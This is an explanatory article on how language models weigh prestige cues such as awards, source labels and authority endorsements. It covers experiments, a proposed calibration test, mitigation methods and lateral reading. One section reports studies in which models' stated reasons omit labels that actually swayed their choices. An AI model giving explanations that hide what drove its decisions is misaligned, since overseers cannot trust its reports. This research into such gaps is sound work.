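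In another test, a student and a professor each accused the other of striking first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot but had no documents. When the student had the report, GPT-5.6 Terra gave protective advice to the student alone in 130 runs and to both people in 63. When the professor had the same report, the model gave protective advice to both in 196 runs. When Claude advised only one person, that person nearly always had the report.

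These findings have only limited bearing on factual claims. Lee asked who deserved help or protection, and a model can reasonably consider a person's power when answering that. The person with the report also had the visible bruise, so we can't be sure the models were responding to the report. In the sleeping bag test, simple addition adequately described three of the five models that Lee could analyse this way, as it did for Buecheler and colleagues' sales labels.

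The results still make it risky to assume that an award always affects a given model in the same way. A prize might help an unknown doctor's book more than a famous doctor's, or make a supplement seller's page look more like advertising.

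## How to test whether a model gives prestige the right weight

Most of the experiments described so far test for invariance, or giving the same answer whatever the source label is. Jinadu and colleagues, for example, hold models to this standard unless the user has asked for something like highly cited work. By this standard, the best possible model would have a flip rate of zero.

Invariance is a good standard only for labels that are irrelevant to the question. If two health books disagree and one has won a selective prize for accuracy, a model that gives the same answer whether or not the prize is mentioned may have ignored useful evidence. For informative labels, the right standard is calibrated weighting, which means the model should change its judgement exactly as much as the label's likelihood ratio warrants.

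A low flip rate doesn't show why a model kept its answers. The model may have had better evidence, or it may ignore all labels. A high flip rate is just as ambiguous, because a model can reasonably use a weak label to break a tie.

Flip rates also depend on how close the decision was without the label. A label that multiplies the odds by 4 changes a model's answer if it moves the probability from 45% to 77%, but not if it moves it from 10% to 31%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports this pattern in eight models that, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. In most of the tests, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that the models had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%.

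Good calibration in the usual sense isn't enough either. A calibrated model is right, for instance, on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. On one set of questions, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points for a model called D1 and 18 for one called Clef. Yet irrelevant cues changed almost exactly the same share of each model's verdicts.

### A proposed test

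Nobody seems to have run a test of calibrated weighting on real awards. One could work like this:

1. Write a passage from a fictional health book that makes a factual claim. The claim should be one that the model can't settle from memory, so vitamin D and colds would be a poor choice.
2. Prepare four versions of the passage: one with no label, one with a selective prize, one with a vanity award and one with an award that doesn't exist.
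3. Show the model each version in a separate conversation and ask how likely the claim is to be true.
4. Calculate how far each label shifted the answer, and compare this with the shift that the label warrants.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. On this scale, a label with a given likelihood ratio should always cause the same shift, whatever the model believed before:

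shift = log-odds with the label − log-odds without it

error = shift − ln(likelihood ratio)

Suppose that fact-checkers have found that the selective prize is four times as common on sources of true claims as on sources of false ones, and that the vanity award is equally common on both. The warranted shifts are then ln(4) = 1.39 and ln(1) = 0. Here are three invented models that all give the unlabelled claim a 50% chance:

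| Model | Belief with selective prize | Error | Belief with vanity award | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both awards | 80% | 0 | 75% | +1.10 |
| Ignores both awards | 50% | −1.39 | 50% | 0 |
| Weighs both correctly | 80% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The model that trusts both awards weighs the selective prize correctly, but its belief also rises to 75% in response to the vanity award, which carries no information. The model that ignores both awards would pass any invariance test, even though its error on the selective prize is larger than the other model's error on the vanity award.

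Which of these two models is worse depends on how often each label appears. In the earlier invented example, 25 of the 2,000 health books had the selective prize, and 80 had a vanity award that was equally common on reliable and unreliable books. Across those 105 books, the average error would be 0.84 for the model that trusts both awards and 0.33 for the model that ignores both. Both policies are bad, but ignoring every award could be better than trusting every award where vanity awards are common. Researchers should therefore report the error for each label separately and weight any average by how common the labels are.

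The likelihood ratio also has to match the question. The selective prize in the earlier example had a ratio of 4 for whole books but only about 2 for single claims, so a model that raised its probability for a claim from 50% to 80% because of that prize would be giving the prize too much weight.

Testing a model with an invented award shows how much of its reaction comes from the word "award" itself. If the invented award shifts the model's belief as far as a selective real prize does, the model probably isn't using any knowledge of the real prize. Researchers could then describe how the invented award chooses its winners. In one version, three nutrition researchers might choose one winner from 700 entries, and in another, 97 of 129 entrants might become finalists. A model that can judge awards should react much more to the first version.

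Another version could include the trial reports behind the claim. The prize should then shift the model's belief much less, because it adds little information once the model has the direct evidence.

### Tests with a source of known accuracy

Researchers can avoid the problem of finding a real award's ratio by inventing a source and deciding how accurate it is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with two small models, versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. The models answered four-option exam questions along with a hint from a predictor. The prompt stated how often the predictor was right, and the researchers assumed that it chose evenly among the wrong options otherwise. If it is right with probability r, its hint should shift the log-odds of the suggested answer by:

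warranted shift = ln(3r ÷ (1 − r))

The shift should be zero when r, the predictor's accuracy, is 25%, because the predictor is only guessing. Guo and colleagues compared nine values of r. Raising r from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the shift grew by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer when the predictor was only guessing, and even when they were told it was never right.

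So the models gave too much weight to the presence of a hint and too little to the quality of its source. They could still move away from an answer. When a professor said that an option was *not* the answer, its log-odds fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

In another test, the hint came from a professor, a friend or a dog. "My dog thinks the answer is" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average in both models, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 88%. Some of this effect may be sycophancy, since a model could take the dog's opinion as a playful way of stating the user's own. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by 0.44.

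These results fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that, for Gemma-3-4B, whether a source was named mattered much more than which source it was. A model like that would probably react to a vanity award much as it would to a selective prize. But Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, studied the opposite mistake, ignoring an informative source. They tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A reporter draws a chip from one urn and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The model isn't told this figure, so it has to estimate the reporter's reliability and then judge which urn the chip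 came from. If it estimates 50%, it gives the report no weight. The report would be worth at most ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, the same as the selective prize in the table, even if each urn held only one colour.

The models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt called the reporter just "another participant", 17% when it called him a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it called him a Black elementary-school boy. They often justified this as impartiality, saying for example that they had not used the participant's race or age.

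An analysis of only the sessions in which the models judged the reporter would have missed the problem, because in those sessions Black reporters received slightly more trust than white ones. Arnold and colleagues therefore count every refusal as a reliability of 50%:

overall reliability = (1 − refusal rate) × average reliability when judged + refusal rate × 50%

The model with the widest gap refused to judge Black reporters 46% of the time and white reporters 9% of the time. If it rated both groups 80% reliable on average when it did judge them, their overall figures would be about 66% and 77%.

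A test of awards should likewise let a model say that it can't tell whether the claim is true, because a forced answer may express no real belief. But if researchers drop the "can't tell" answers from the analysis, a model could look well calibrated while refusing to consider most prizewinners. They could instead count each "can't tell" as no shift, which is an error of 1.39 for the selective prize and zero for the vanity award, and report how often each label leads to that answer.

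### Measuring what a model believes

Models asked directly for a probability often choose numbers near 0% or 100%. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that a model that has answered 100% can't go higher, so supporting evidence will seem to have no effect. Jhang instead asked models for five possible estimates with a weight for each, and averaged them. This reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 versions of the experiment, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, but in some versions the averages also responded less to new information.

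Asking a model directly for the likelihood ratio seems to work even worse. In one part of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of the ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite. A ratio is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to the evidence if the hypothesis is false. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking for the logarithm of the ratio gave inflated numbers that often pointed in the wrong direction. Asking for two scores from 0 to 10 and calculating a ratio from them worked better.

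Guo and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities. They had the models answer each question up to 500 times and counted how often each answer appeared. To avoid infinite log-odds when a model always gave the same answer, they added half a count to each side:

log-odds = ln((k + ½) ÷ (n − k + ½))

n is the number of valid answers, and k is the number that match the suggested option. If all 500 answers match, the log-odds are 6.9.

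How often a model gives an answer doesn't exactly measure how confident it is, though. A model that is 60% sure might sensibly give the likelier answer every time, and the log-odds calculated from its answers would then look enormous. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because it tends to exaggerate the models' reactions, and their reactions to stated accuracy were far too small.

Guo and colleagues also found that a hint's average effect on the log-odds was roughly constant for answers that the models had originally chosen between 10% and 90% of the time. This supports using log-odds and suggests that the claims in an award test don't all have to start at 50%. The effect varied a lot from question to question, and the dog tended to have a large influence on the same questions as the friend and the professor. Each claim should therefore appear with every label, so that differences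 between questions aren't mistaken for differences between labels.

Buecheler and colleagues measured the effect of a sales label by raising the product's price. Researchers could also adapt this method to prizes, by adding independent reports that contradict the prizewinner until the model chooses each side half the time. If each report is right 60% of the time, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so between three and four reports should balance a prize with a ratio of 4. This method avoids asking the model for any numbers, but it depends on the model understanding the reports' stated accuracy, which the small models tested by Guo and colleagues did badly.

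### Finding the right weight for a real award

The hardest part of testing with a real award is finding out how much the label should shift the model's probabilities. In Jhang's experiment, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, but the dataset specified only the direction, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether they moved too far.

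Researchers could estimate the ratio by fact-checking claims from a random sample of winners and from a random sample of all similar books:

likelihood ratio = odds that a winner's claim is true ÷ odds that a claim from any similar book is true

The same comparison gave a ratio of about 0.45 for Edelman's website seals. The fact-checkers shouldn't know which books won, because the halo effect could influence them too. They should also choose the claims at random, because they would learn little about the rest if they checked only the most surprising ones.

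A selective prize has few winners, so any estimate of how much weight it deserves will be rough. Suppose fact-checkers examined whole books and found that 20 of 25 winners were reliable, compared with half of all similar books. Winning would then multiply the odds that a book is reliable by an estimated 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 11. A model that gave a book a 50% chance of being reliable before learning that it had won could end up anywhere between 60% and 91% without clearly being wrong. With 250 winners and the same proportions, the interval would be about 2.9 to 5.5. But for many prizes, getting that many winners means combining decades of them, and the prize may have changed in that time.

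One objection is that no award has a single ratio. A prize for medical writing may be strong evidence that a book's account of a drug trial is reliable, but weak evidence that its chapter on the history of medicine is. Researchers could estimate a separate ratio for each subject, but each estimate would then rely on even fewer books.

Another objection is that reliability is hard to score. Checkers can look up a quotation or a dose in an afternoon, but a claim about diet and heart disease may stay disputed for decades. A test limited to claims that checkers can settle would be more objective, but its designers would have to assume that authors who are careful about doses are careful about everything else, which may be false.

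These are serious problems for a test that requires an exact number, but some conclusions don't need one. If fact-checkers find that winners of one award are clearly more reliable than winners of another, a model should give the first award more weight.

Researchers could also test whether a model's judgments are consistent with its own probability estimates. *BASIL* (2025) does this for sycophancy. It asks a model how likely a claim is before and after some evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. It then uses Bayes' rule to check whether the answers are consistent. This needs no fact-checking, but a model could pass while being wrong about the world. For example, a model that overestimated how often vanity awards go to accurate books would still pass if it weighted the awards according to that estimate.

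Jhang cites a 2026 study in which Ashkinaze and colleagues tested models against the measured reliability of real sources. The models were barely better than chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. This suggests the proposed test would find substantial errors, although popularity and awards are different signals.

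### Ruling out other explanations

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the label, the simplest being chance. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they added a cue. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, compared with 1.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Without the subtraction, Haiku would have looked more biased than it was.

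The order of the options matters too. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that the order and names of the options influenced GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, even when the prompt said that both were random. Newer models are less affected. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance and 21% of GPT-4o's, but no more than 6% for any of the five text-generating models from 2026. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results is still easy, and it is necessary for all eight models that return probabilities.

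A test should also attach the award to true and false claims equally often. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers, and the models that return probabilities tended to become less likely to choose the answer that had them. When the worse answer had the citations, a typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, which looks like good judgement, but when the better answer had them, accuracy fell to 41%.

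Testing with fictional books and authors prevents a model from relying on what it learned about them in training, but the awards have to be real to test what it has learned about awards. With a famous award such as the Pulitzer Prize, the model may have memorized every past winner and detect that the fictional book isn't among them. Researchers could choose a year after the model's training data ends, or use respected specialist prizes whose winners few people have written about.

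The test also needs a version with no label, and Germani and Spitale (2025) show why in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, including vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no source and nine times with a named one, such as "a person from France" or another model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

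When no source was given, the models mostly agreed with each other, and average ratings were above 0.9 whichever model had written the statements. Their ratings diverged when they saw a source, because it affected some models much more than others. On international politics, describing the author as "a person from China" lowered Deepseek's average rating by 24.4 percentage points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Across all topics the effect was much smaller, and even Deepseek's average fell by only 6.2 points.

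Labelling the source just "a person" also changed ratings slightly, raising o3-mini's and lowering those of the other three models. An award test should therefore include a version with no label and one with a neutral label, perhaps a line saying that the book is available in paperback. Otherwise researchers might mistake the effect of adding any line for the effect of the award. Lukassen and colleagues found this kind of effect when they gave judges a note about an answer's supposed writer. A note that the writer was a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as notes that the writer was, for example, female or a refugee.

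Germani and Spitale's study is a test of invariance, because its statements were opinions with no correct rating. It also shows how a label can change the question a model answers. Deepseek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model was apparently judging whether the opinion suited the author, so a test of awards should have the model judge whether a specific factual claim is true.

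The last control is to make the task realistic. A chatbot usually finds an award in a biography or on a bookshop page, among many other details. A test that puts the award on a separate line just before the question will probably exaggerate its effect. Wording can also matter. When Jhang introduced new information with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something the model had learned, the information had less influence in 13 of the 15 versions of the experiment, by 2 to 9 percentage points. A realistic test should also let the chatbot search, because a careful reader would look up the award and might discover that three quarters of entrants become finalists.

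### Why a model's explanations can't replace the test

Models' explanations often omit the labels that influenced them, much as models' stated preferences often differ from their choices. Counting how often the explanations mention an award would therefore be an unreliable test, though it would take much less work.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The models had to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. The researchers added a line about each text's origin and then swapped the lines. This table shows how swapping "human author" and "large language model" affected the choices between stories:

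| Model | Change in how often it chose the first story, in percentage points | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 0% |

An expert label had a similar effect on GPT-4o's choices between factual answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 points more often when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the expert. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had already reported this result and several of the other GPT-4o figures, so the two papers are better treated as one study than as independent confirmation.

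Models do sometimes mention labels. When the labels showed whether the writer was educated, Qwen3 mentioned them in 76% of its explanations for factual answers and Gemma-3 in 58%, while the other four models did so in 7% or less. Explanations can also overstate a label's influence. Qwen3 mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers and Gemma-3 in 25%, although swapping those labels hardly affected their choices. Someone who read only the explanations would have worried about ethnicity and missed the influence of the human-author label.

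The researchers asked for a short reason, so a model may have had room for only the most important one. That could excuse leaving out a minor influence, but it is a weak excuse for Gemma-3, whose choices between stories depended heavily on the label.

Instructions can widen the gap between what models write and what they do. Jinadu and colleagues counted how often models mentioned prestige when they justified their choice of research paper, and compared this with how often their choice changed after the credentials were swapped:

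| Instruction | Justifications that mentioned prestige | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Do not consider fame, institutions or citations | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Ignore all prestige and judge only the abstract | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strictest instruction removed about three quarters of the mentions but less than a third of the changes. This comparison is a little unfair, because some changes were random and no instruction could have removed them. The experiment that gave middle-ranking papers elite credentials provides a rough upper limit for random changes, since only about 21% of choices changed there for any reason. Even if all of those changes were random, the instruction would have removed only about half of the changes caused by the swap. A company that checked only the justifications would think the instruction worked much better than it did.

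Once a test has found an effect, the model's explanations can still suggest what caused it. Germani and Spitale could measure Deepseek's drop from 0.85 to 0 without reading its reasoning, but they wouldn't have guessed from the numbers alone that it was judging whether the opinion suited the author.

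## How models could be taught to weigh prestige better

Models need to trust vanity awards less without losing their trust in selective prizes. Most methods that researchers have tried aim only to weaken the influence of a label or a name, so they can succeed at that and still leave a model that ignores good evidence.

### Telling a model what to ignore

The easiest approach is to add an instruction to the prompt. In their news experiment, Khan and colleagues told models not to let preconceived notions about certain outlets sway them, and to consider whether an article gave a well-rounded view and backed up its claims. This hardly changed the models' preferences.

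Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild instruction and a strict one. On average, the mild one barely reduced how often swapped credentials changed a model's choice of research paper. But the average hides opposite effects in different models:

| Model | Choices changed, neutral prompt | Choices changed, mild instruction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% | +4.4 |
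| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 53.6% | +2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.8% | −5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49.0% | 42.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 65.2% | −8.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8% | 32.4% | −12.4 |

The instruction seems to have backfired in the three most capable models. None of their increases is statistically significant alone, but they average 3.9 points, and if the instruction had no effect, an average that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The strict instruction reduced the changes in all eight models.

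The wording may explain the difference. The mild instruction told models to disregard the authors' fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts, and to judge a paper's methodology and relevance. It didn't mention the journal or conference, which had more influence than any other signal in the researchers' pilot. An abstract reveals little about methodology, so a capable model that obeyed may have relied more on the one prestige signal the instruction still allowed. The strict instruction ruled out venues too. Jinadu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the four smaller models that improved under the mild wording.

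When middle-ranking papers received invented elite credentials, even the strict instruction reduced the share of changed choices only from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help models resist swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. If so, instructions would do little to counter vanity awards. But many of the changed choices were probably random, so this conclusion may be too pessimistic.

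### Telling it what to use instead

Instructions work better when they give a model another criterion to decide by. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. Without guidance, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time and the fastest 53.9% of the time. It chose the cheapest 70% of the time when told to choose by price, and the fastest 69.3% of the time when told to choose by delivery speed. Some smaller models didn't respond to either instruction.

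The shopping tests in *Source Preference in the Wild* fit the same pattern. Telling models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with the price barely changed their preference between shops, but adding the missing price or telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap weakened it.

A model told to ignore a name still has to choose between two nearly identical options. The instruction gives it no new way to separate them, so its old preference can still decide the choice. A price, or a belief about prices, gives it another basis for choosing. Models also often fail to mention the labels that influenced them, so they may not be able to correct for a label reliably when told to.

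To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues prompted models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess how credible those sources were, and not let simple repetition influence their choice. This gave models a procedure but no new facts. It reduced the effect of repetition in most cases, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources. Leaving out the sentence about repetition made the prompt only slightly less effective.

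Telling a model to "ignore all awards" would therefore probably do little, and if it did work, the model would ignore selective prizes too. A factual sentence such as "this award named 97 of its 129 entrants as finalists" seems more promising, although nobody appears to have tested one. Such a sentence could be true each time it was used, whereas the researchers used the sentence about cheap shops whether or not the shop was cheap. But somebody would have to find the numbers for every award.

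### Training a model to discount repetition

Training can change a model's behaviour without relying on users to write the right prompt. Schuster and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers. The teacher was the original Gemma-3-4B, which they left unchanged, and the student was a copy with about 16 million extra adjustable numbers.

Each training example had two versions. In one, a pair of conflicting records appeared once each. In the other, one of the two records appeared twice. The student's training minimised this quantity:

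loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without the repeat, student without the repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without the repeat, student with the repeat)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives the two possible answers probabilities p and 1 − p, and the student gives them q and 1 − q, then:

D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

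It is zero when the probabilities match. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary conflicts, so that training doesn't erase its source preferences. The term weighted 0.8 penalises the student if a repeated record moves it away from the answer the teacher gave without the repeat.

Suppose a newspaper and a private person give conflicting versions of a fact, and the teacher gives the newspaper's version a 70% chance of being right. When the person's record appears twice, the student's probability for the newspaper's version drops to 40%. D is then about 0.18, and this example adds about 0.15 to the loss. The penalty disappears once the student gives the newspaper's version 70% with or without the extra copy.

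The training was cheap. It used 1,500 examples about 12 fictional people, places and other entities, and took less than an hour on one graphics card. The examples involved only newspapers and private persons. Schuster and colleagues then tested the student on 361 other entities with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added the prompt about assessing credibility:

| Conflict | Effect of repetition | Preference for the agency without repetition |
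|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Agency against social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in one comparison and 78.3% in the other. In the comparison with no source, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In the comparison with social media users, that preference nearly tripled, so the method did not just preserve the existing preference. These results come from one small model and reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt.

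The same method could address repeated publicity about an award. One version of an example would mention the prize once, and the other would repeat it in the author's biography, a press release and a local newspaper. A model trained only on repetitions like these might also learn to discount real corroboration, so the training data should include reports by other people who checked the facts independently, which deserve extra weight.

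Distillation also can't correct the teacher model's errors. If the teacher gives weight to a vanity award, the student learns to give it the same weight, however often the award appears. To change an award's weight, a developer needs training examples that contain the right answer.

### Changing which source has the better answer

Song and colleagues created preferences for invented shops by controlling how often each shop's name appeared on the better product. They then used the same technique to weaken a real preference. Before the training, three small models favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, choosing it in 53.7% to 62.7% of tests where both products met the request equally well.

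The researchers again trained each model on 5,000 pairs of products. In the balanced version, Amazon's name was on the better product exactly half the time, so following the name gained the model nothing. The results against Etsy were typical:

| Model | Before training | Amazon better in 50% of pairs | Amazon better in 80% | Amazon better in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.5% | 51.8% | 79.0% | 23.8% |
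| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 51.9% | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 62.7% | 51.0% | 82.5% | 17.7% |

Balanced training brought Amazon's selection rate to between 49.7% and 51.9% across all three rival shops. Balanced data is right for a label with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as a vanity award that is equally common on reliable and unreliable books. But it would wrongly remove a model's preference for books that won a selective prize.

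The last two columns are more encouraging because they suggest developers can set how strong a preference is, as well as remove it. After training in which Amazon had the better product 80% of the time, the models chose Amazon about 80% of the time. But a well-calibrated shopper with no other information would choose Amazon every time, so this isn't calibrated weighting.

As with the invented shops, the final tests used only ties, so they don't show whether balanced training would stop a model from choosing a worse product from a favoured shop. Amazon's products may be better in ways the listings leave out, in which case an even split would be a mistake.

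### Removing deference from inside the model

Kumar and Chopra intervened in the model's internal activity without retraining it. They had found that a note from a "verified source" could overturn most of a model's correct answers, and that this deference was partly separate from agreement with users. For the remedy they calculated an authority direction from questions with correct endorsements, wrong endorsements and none:

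authority direction = (average activations with a correct endorsement − average with none) + (average activations with a wrong endorsement − average with none)

The researchers subtracted the part of the direction that overlapped with the model's general role as an assistant, then removed the remaining direction while the model was answering. This table gives the share of answers that went along with a wrong endorsement before and after the removal. For PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the researchers reused the direction they had calculated from trivia.

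| Model | Trivia | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

The remedy nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3.5, helped moderately in three models and did almost nothing in Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra chose the settings that worked best in their searches, so they might work somewhat less well on new questions. In a related test, they removed the similar source direction when the endorsement appeared in a system message or a retrieved document, and the rate of wrong answers fell by about 20 to 31 percentage points.

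Removing the authority direction probably also makes a model less responsive to sources that are right, because Kumar and Chopra included correct endorsements when they calculated it. They did this to keep the direction from representing only false endorsements, which makes it a better measure of endorsement in general. They say they didn't test whether removing it has this effect.

They did check for general damage, using 300 exam questions and 200 school mathematics problems per model. They detected no loss of accuracy, but the samples were too small to rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. None of the questions contained endorsements, so these tests couldn't measure the effect on justified trust.

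Researchers could easily test the effect of removing the direction by taking questions that a model answers wrongly by itself, adding a correct answer from a good source, and counting how many mistakes the model corrects before and after the removal. If Qwen3.5 stopped accepting good corrections about as often as it stopped accepting bad ones, the removal would just have made it ignore sources. Removing only half of the direction wouldn't solve this, because it would weaken the influence of both a Nobel Prize and a vanity award.

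### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses a related problem. By default, it gives no authority to instructions inside web pages and other retrieved material. A model that follows this rule won't recommend a book because the book's page tells it to. But Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could ignore such an instruction and still accept the page's false claims.

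Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, deals more directly with belief. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be suitably sceptical of content from unreliable websites and calibrated about its own confidence. These are good aims, but a model still has to work out which websites are unreliable and which awards are meaningful, and an award's own page will rarely help with that.

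### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers have a method for this. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a page and studied its appearance, references and tone, while the fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. One of the sites belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, the small group that Levy uses as an example of a misleading sign of expertise. Its website looks professional, so readers learn much more about the group from other sites.

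Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes it as leaving the page in question to look at independent evidence. A model with a search tool could apply it to an award as follows:

1. Find the award's full name, year and category. If the page says only "award-winning" and a search doesn't reveal which award it was, give the label almost no weight.
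2. Check that the book is on the organiser's list of winners, and whether it won or was only a finalist.
3. Find out who runs the award, using pages that neither the author nor the organiser wrote.
4. Look for the entry fee and for anything the organiser sells to winners, such as stickers, certificates and gala tickets.
5. Compare the number of entries with the number of books honoured.
6. Find out who the judges are, whether they know the subject, and whether accuracy is among their criteria.
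7. Search for warnings from author watchdogs and for later corrections or withdrawals of the prize.

The number of books honoured is especially useful because it can limit what an award is worth even if the judges are perfect. If half of the entrants are reliable and three quarters of all entrants become finalists, as in Garden's award, at most two thirds of the finalists can be reliable:

highest possible share of reliable books = share of entrants that are reliable ÷ share of entrants honoured = 50% ÷ 75% = 67%

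If an award names a large share of its entrants as finalists, a model can work out that "finalist" means little without knowing anything about the judges. A longlist of 10 books out of 727 is much more selective, but its value as evidence of reliability still depends on how well the judges recognise reliable books.

Looking up every award would be slow. If a search returns ten pages that each mention three awards, the model would have to look up 30 awards before answering. It should usually look for direct evidence on the disputed claim first. Investigating an award makes sense when that evidence doesn't exist or the model can't access it.

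The search results can also mislead. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests models in small artificial internets, where they can search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Its prompt warns that articles may contain errors or fabrications and encourages models to compare several sources. The researchers left out specific advice on criticising sources to measure how the models behave without it.

When several sources copy the same press release, comparing them is less useful than lateral reading, because they will agree with one another and the model will only find a problem if it looks into the organiser behind them. An artificial internet would be a good place to test this for awards. Its designers could include an organiser's site, several copied news stories and one watchdog report, then record whether the model opens the report.

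As a shortcut, some systems use a list of ratings. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a fact-checking program that looks up a publisher on Media Bias/Fact Check before using its text. *WildSEEK* (2026) uses the same organisation's ratings to score the sites that models retrieve, but warns that they cover only Western sources. A list is fast and consistent, and its compilers have already done some of the lateral reading, but it won't cover a website that launched last month. For book awards, the closest equivalent is probably the ratings from the Alliance of Independent Authors, though the Alliance also has its partner members' interests to consider.

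*The SMeL Test* (2025) examines whether models have the basic media literacy that human researchers use to sort through documents. It cites Google's AI Overviews, which advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently after treating jokes from Reddit and *The Onion* as fact. Those mistakes were easy for people to spot, but a plausible award with a gold seal is harder to judge, and no published test seems to have required a model to investigate one.

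### Allowing for motives

The fee and the stickers matter because they give an organiser a reason to praise books that don't deserve it. Psychologists call the habit of taking such reasons into account vigilance. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes it as using what we already believe about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to decide how far their words should change our minds. The paper suggests that several known faults of language models, including sycophancy, are partly failures of vigilance.

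People are fairly good at taking a source's motives into account. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates vigilance in language models, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded. It also cites recent evidence that people's judgements are best described by a Bayesian model that accounts for why an adviser is giving the advice.

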